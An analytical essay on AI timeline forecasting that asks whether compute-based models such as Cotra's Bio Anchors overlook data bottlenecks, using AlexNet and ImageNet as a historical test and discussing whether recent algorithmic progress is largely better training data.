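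In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky spells out the assumption that transformative AI would probably follow once someone could pay for the computing. He accepts that giving a system enough tries at the key task may prove too difficult, but he still thinks the forecast is more likely to be too late than too early.

Later models are still based mainly on compute. Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses "effective compute", meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software, and Ho and colleagues describe it as an integrated economic model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a more recent revision by the forecaster Crox, who used actual figures for 2020 to 2025 and AI companies' plans. He split the growth of effective compute into factors such as spending, the price of compute and the length of training runs, and found that Cotra and Davidson had both underestimated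 that growth.

Some current models estimate how fast AI could improve once it automates AI research. According to Epoch AI, software progress in these models depends either on research effort alone or on both research effort and the compute for experiments. Neither version has a separate input for data.

### When compute can stand for data

Leaving data out is reasonable if developers can always get more of it. Compute is easy to measure, while data and algorithms have no standard units. Epoch AI also points out that many old designs became competitive only when researchers had more compute, and that training compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, far more than algorithms had improved.

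The mathematics of language models gives a more exact defence. Ho and colleagues start from an equation that other researchers had fitted to transformers in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

In the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, L is the model's error in predicting text, E is the part that no model can remove, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Training compute C is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Setting the derivative of L to zero with C fixed shows that the error is lowest when aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. If a and b are equal, the best model size and the best amount of text both grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times as much text.

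The next table uses invented numbers, with both exponents at 0.3 and each removable term starting at 1.

| Compute | Removable error if text grows too | Removable error if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.25 + 1.00 = 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.06 + 1.00 = 1.06 |

If developers can always get more text, compute alone determines the error, so a forecast can ignore data without losing accuracy. If the amount of text is fixed, the first hundredfold increase in compute still reduces the error considerably, but the second reduces it by only 0.19. The equation doesn't account for repeated passes through the same text, which might help for a while, as they did in Zhai and colleagues' experiments with images.

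Similarly, in Cotra's formula, a hundred times the compute goes with almost eight times as many samples if the horizon and the ratio of operations to weights are fixed. Her forecast therefore allows for growing data needs, but it assumes that the supply of data will keep up.

### A forecast for AlexNet, made in 2006

Even if a forecaster in 2006 had known that the winning network would take 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, their predicted date would still have depended on how much compute they considered affordable.

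| Rule for "affordable" | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One run within two months on two graphics cards | 2007 | 5 years early |
| The same, but older methods need more compute | about 2009 | 3 years early |
| 66 full runs in about a year on two graphics cards | 2010 | 2 years early |
| One run within two months on one ordinary processor | about 2014 | 2 years late |

The second forecast extends Hernandez and Brown's trend backwards, so the compute required doubles with every 16 months further back from 2012. The third allows for the repeated runs needed to develop a network. The last assumes a forecaster who did not foresee that graphics cards would become usable for this work and expected ordinary processors to double in speed every two years. Training would have taken 2.3 years on a 2006 processor, so cutting it to two months would have required almost four doublings.

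The five-year gap in the first row is only an upper bound on the timing effect, because methods were also missing and a lack of labels can account for at most three of those years.

A five-year error is large when the forecaster expected the event within a year. A five-year wait for data would matter much less in a forecast with a range as wide as Cotra's, which Karnofsky summarises as a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

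### A requirement taken from the wrong method

Nobody in 2006 could have known how much compute AlexNet would require. A more realistic forecaster would have estimated how much more compute the best existing method needed. For Fisher vectors, that means extrapolating how much compute they would need to match AlexNet's top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest images.

Sánchez and colleagues had cut the error from 35.8% to 26.9% by making their vectors about 16 times as long. If longer vectors had kept helping at that rate, reaching 17.0% would have taken vectors another 22 times as long. If the compute needed grows in proportion to vector length and affordable compute doubles every two years, that increase would take nine years, so a forecaster in 2011 would have predicted reaching 17.0% in 2020.

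But the next sixteenfold increase in length lowered the error by only about 1.2 points. At that rate, the vectors would have had to be about 500 million times as long as the longest ones tested, which would have taken 58 years of doublings, until about 2069. Extrapolating from labels would have been just as discouraging, since ten more points on the Flickr test would have taken nearly 300 million photographs, while AlexNet needed 1.2 million.

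Overlooking new methods makes a forecast too late, while assuming that data will keep up with compute makes it too early. A forecast that makes both mistakes could come close to the right date by luck. Cotra's estimate of the compute required assumes the algorithms of 2020, with an allowance for gradual improvement, so a sudden change of method could make it far too high. Epoch AI notes that she expects her model to underestimate the chances of transformative AI in the long run, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

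### Two ways to add data to a forecast

One repair is to make the compute requirement depend on the available data. Solving the two-term error formula for compute gives

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{\text{target error} - B/D^{b}}\right)^{1/a}$$

The requirement changes as follows for a target error of 10%, using the formula's earlier invented values (A = 20 points, B = 8 points, both exponents 0.3).

| Labels (multiples of the starting amount) | Error due to too few labels | Compute needed (multiples of the starting amount) |
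|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 56 |
| 1 | 8.0% | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | about 12 million |
| 0.4 | 10.5% | no amount is enough |

As the error due to missing labels approaches the target error, the compute needed to reach the target rises without limit. In 2007, a forecast that accounted for this error would have given a condition for deep networks to win instead of a date. Since AlexNet's design lost heavily to Fisher vectors on small collections of labeled photographs, the condition would have been that somebody first build a much larger collection, perhaps of 70,000 photographs or more by the rough extrapolation from the Caltech results.

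A forecaster has to know how quickly the new method improves with data. By 2006, nobody had measured this rate for large photographs, and equations fitted to published results, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's, can greatly underestimate it.

The other way to fix the forecast is to also predict when enough labeled data will be available, and use the later of the two dates. Li's plans for ImageNet show what this method would have predicted.

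| Assumption about labels, starting in 2007 | Compute ready | Labels ready | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels appear when needed | 2007 | – | 2007 |
| Students check all of ImageNet | 2007 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Students check a tenth of it, about what AlexNet used | 2007 | about 2009 | 2009 |
| Workers on Mechanical Turk check all of it | 2007 | 2009 | 2009 |

Two of the three forecasts that include a date for labels come within three years of the actual date, and missing methods can explain their remaining error. The third is 13 years too late, a far bigger error than leaving data out would cause. It uses Li's own calculation that students would need more than 18 years to collect the labels. A forecaster who relied on that calculation would have been wrong about how many labels a deep network needed, and would also have missed a new way of collecting them that was already available.

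An estimate of when enough labeled data will be available is useful mainly as a range. It is also harder to extrapolate from past trends than an estimate for compute, because it can depend on one research group's decision to build a dataset.

### Is "algorithmic progress" mostly better data?

Forecasts of language models may also count some of the effect of data as improvement in software. Forecasters measure software improvement with the compute multiplier, which Epoch AI's best guess has growing about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at this rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how design changes could account for that.

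In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Developers used to train models on nearly raw web pages. They now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. In support, Epoch AI notes that the data company Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

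Training a model to imitate a larger one can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so repeating an achievement through imitation takes less compute than reaching it for the first time.

Epoch AI also considers the rival explanation that a few changes in method save more compute in larger training runs. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older kind of language network, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A developer who switched to transformers once and then kept scaling up would appear to make algorithmic progress every year. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating by another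 factor of 100,000.

The other such change was a new balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four. It counts as an algorithmic improvement, but it meant training smaller models on more text, so it would have helped little if that text had not been available.

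Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that better data matters, but gives it a smaller role than Millidge does. He looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, a roughly 600-fold saving over seven years. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient code and 8 to better data. Data would then be the largest single factor but account for less than half of the software gain on a logarithmic scale. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. The 2026 experiment that combined recipes with text collections is better evidence, and it supports Millidge more, because newer text saved more compute than newer recipes did.

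The answer also depends on the measure of performance. Gundlach and colleagues could account for most of an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress by Ho and colleagues without any improvement in data, which seems to contradict Millidge. But that estimate was based on how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes points out in the discussion below his post that better training data helps little with this. Filtered and purpose-written data is meant to improve performance on tests and practical tasks, so Millidge could be right about those even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about text prediction.

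One exchange in that discussion shows how hard it is to tell the two apart using published results. A commenter argued that algorithmic gains had been large because Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two public models from 2023 and matched their score on a test of everyday reasoning. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books. Gopher was also the oldest of the three, so general progress in methods cannot explain why it needed less compute. Byrnes acknowledges that DeepMind may still have had unpublished methods, so the example is weak evidence either way.

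Another commenter objected to separating data from algorithms, because better algorithms produce much of the artificial training data, and collections of problems with checkable answers became valuable only once researchers had a method for training on them. This is the same interaction effect as with AlexNet and ImageNet, and the combined gain can again be credited to either the algorithms or the data.

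Whether the gain will continue matters more to a forecast than what it is called. Extending the software trend assumes that developers will keep finding better data at the same pace, and the forecast may be too early if they don't. Ignoring better data can also make a forecast too late. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on Hernandez and Brown's study, which measured the compute needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet, so her estimate included little of the gain from better training data. She assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years. Epoch AI cites an argument that she underestimated software progress and that her median date of around 2050 may therefore have been more than a decade too late. Leaving out improvements in data may be one reason for any underestimate.

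### Tasks with and without ready data

Most of the first large training sets for language models already existed. People had written the web's text for their own purposes, and predicting the next word requires no labels. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion pieces of text, about 3,000 years of reading by Cotra's estimate, and nobody had to check them one by one the way Li's workers had checked photographs. The same was true of code. Cotra mentions a 2019 tool that learned to complete code from about 2 million files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a Microsoft tool trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. In these cases the data was ready before the compute, so the timing effect was close to zero and a compute-only model left out little.

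The ImageNet case is a better guide to tasks that leave no such record. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts more weight on the delay and suggests it could be good.

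New methods can run into the same shortage. In Forethought's words, "Every new paradigm arrives without a corpus", so an AI system that invents a technique has no examples of it to learn from. The system could generate millions of examples itself. Forethought argues that this would add a similar amount of work for each new technique, slowing every step without preventing later steps from being faster than earlier ones. The argument would be weaker if later techniques needed examples that were harder to generate or check.

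AI companies are also less likely to overlook data than computer vision researchers were in 2006. They already spend billions on it, and would presumably spend more if it became the main obstacle. Neglect of data caused much of the delay before ImageNet, but it should cause shorter delays now.

Money helps less when each example takes a long time to produce. Checking a photograph takes seconds, and Li's group could divide the work among many people. If a model has to learn from projects that take a year to succeed or fail, hiring more people produces more examples, but the first results still take a year. Cotra recognised this problem for her longest horizons, and expected that developers would have to run such a model much faster than real time and use human interaction for only a tiny part of its data. Simulations or quicker signals of success would have to supply the rest. Where neither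 exists, a forecast needs a separate estimate of when the data will be available.
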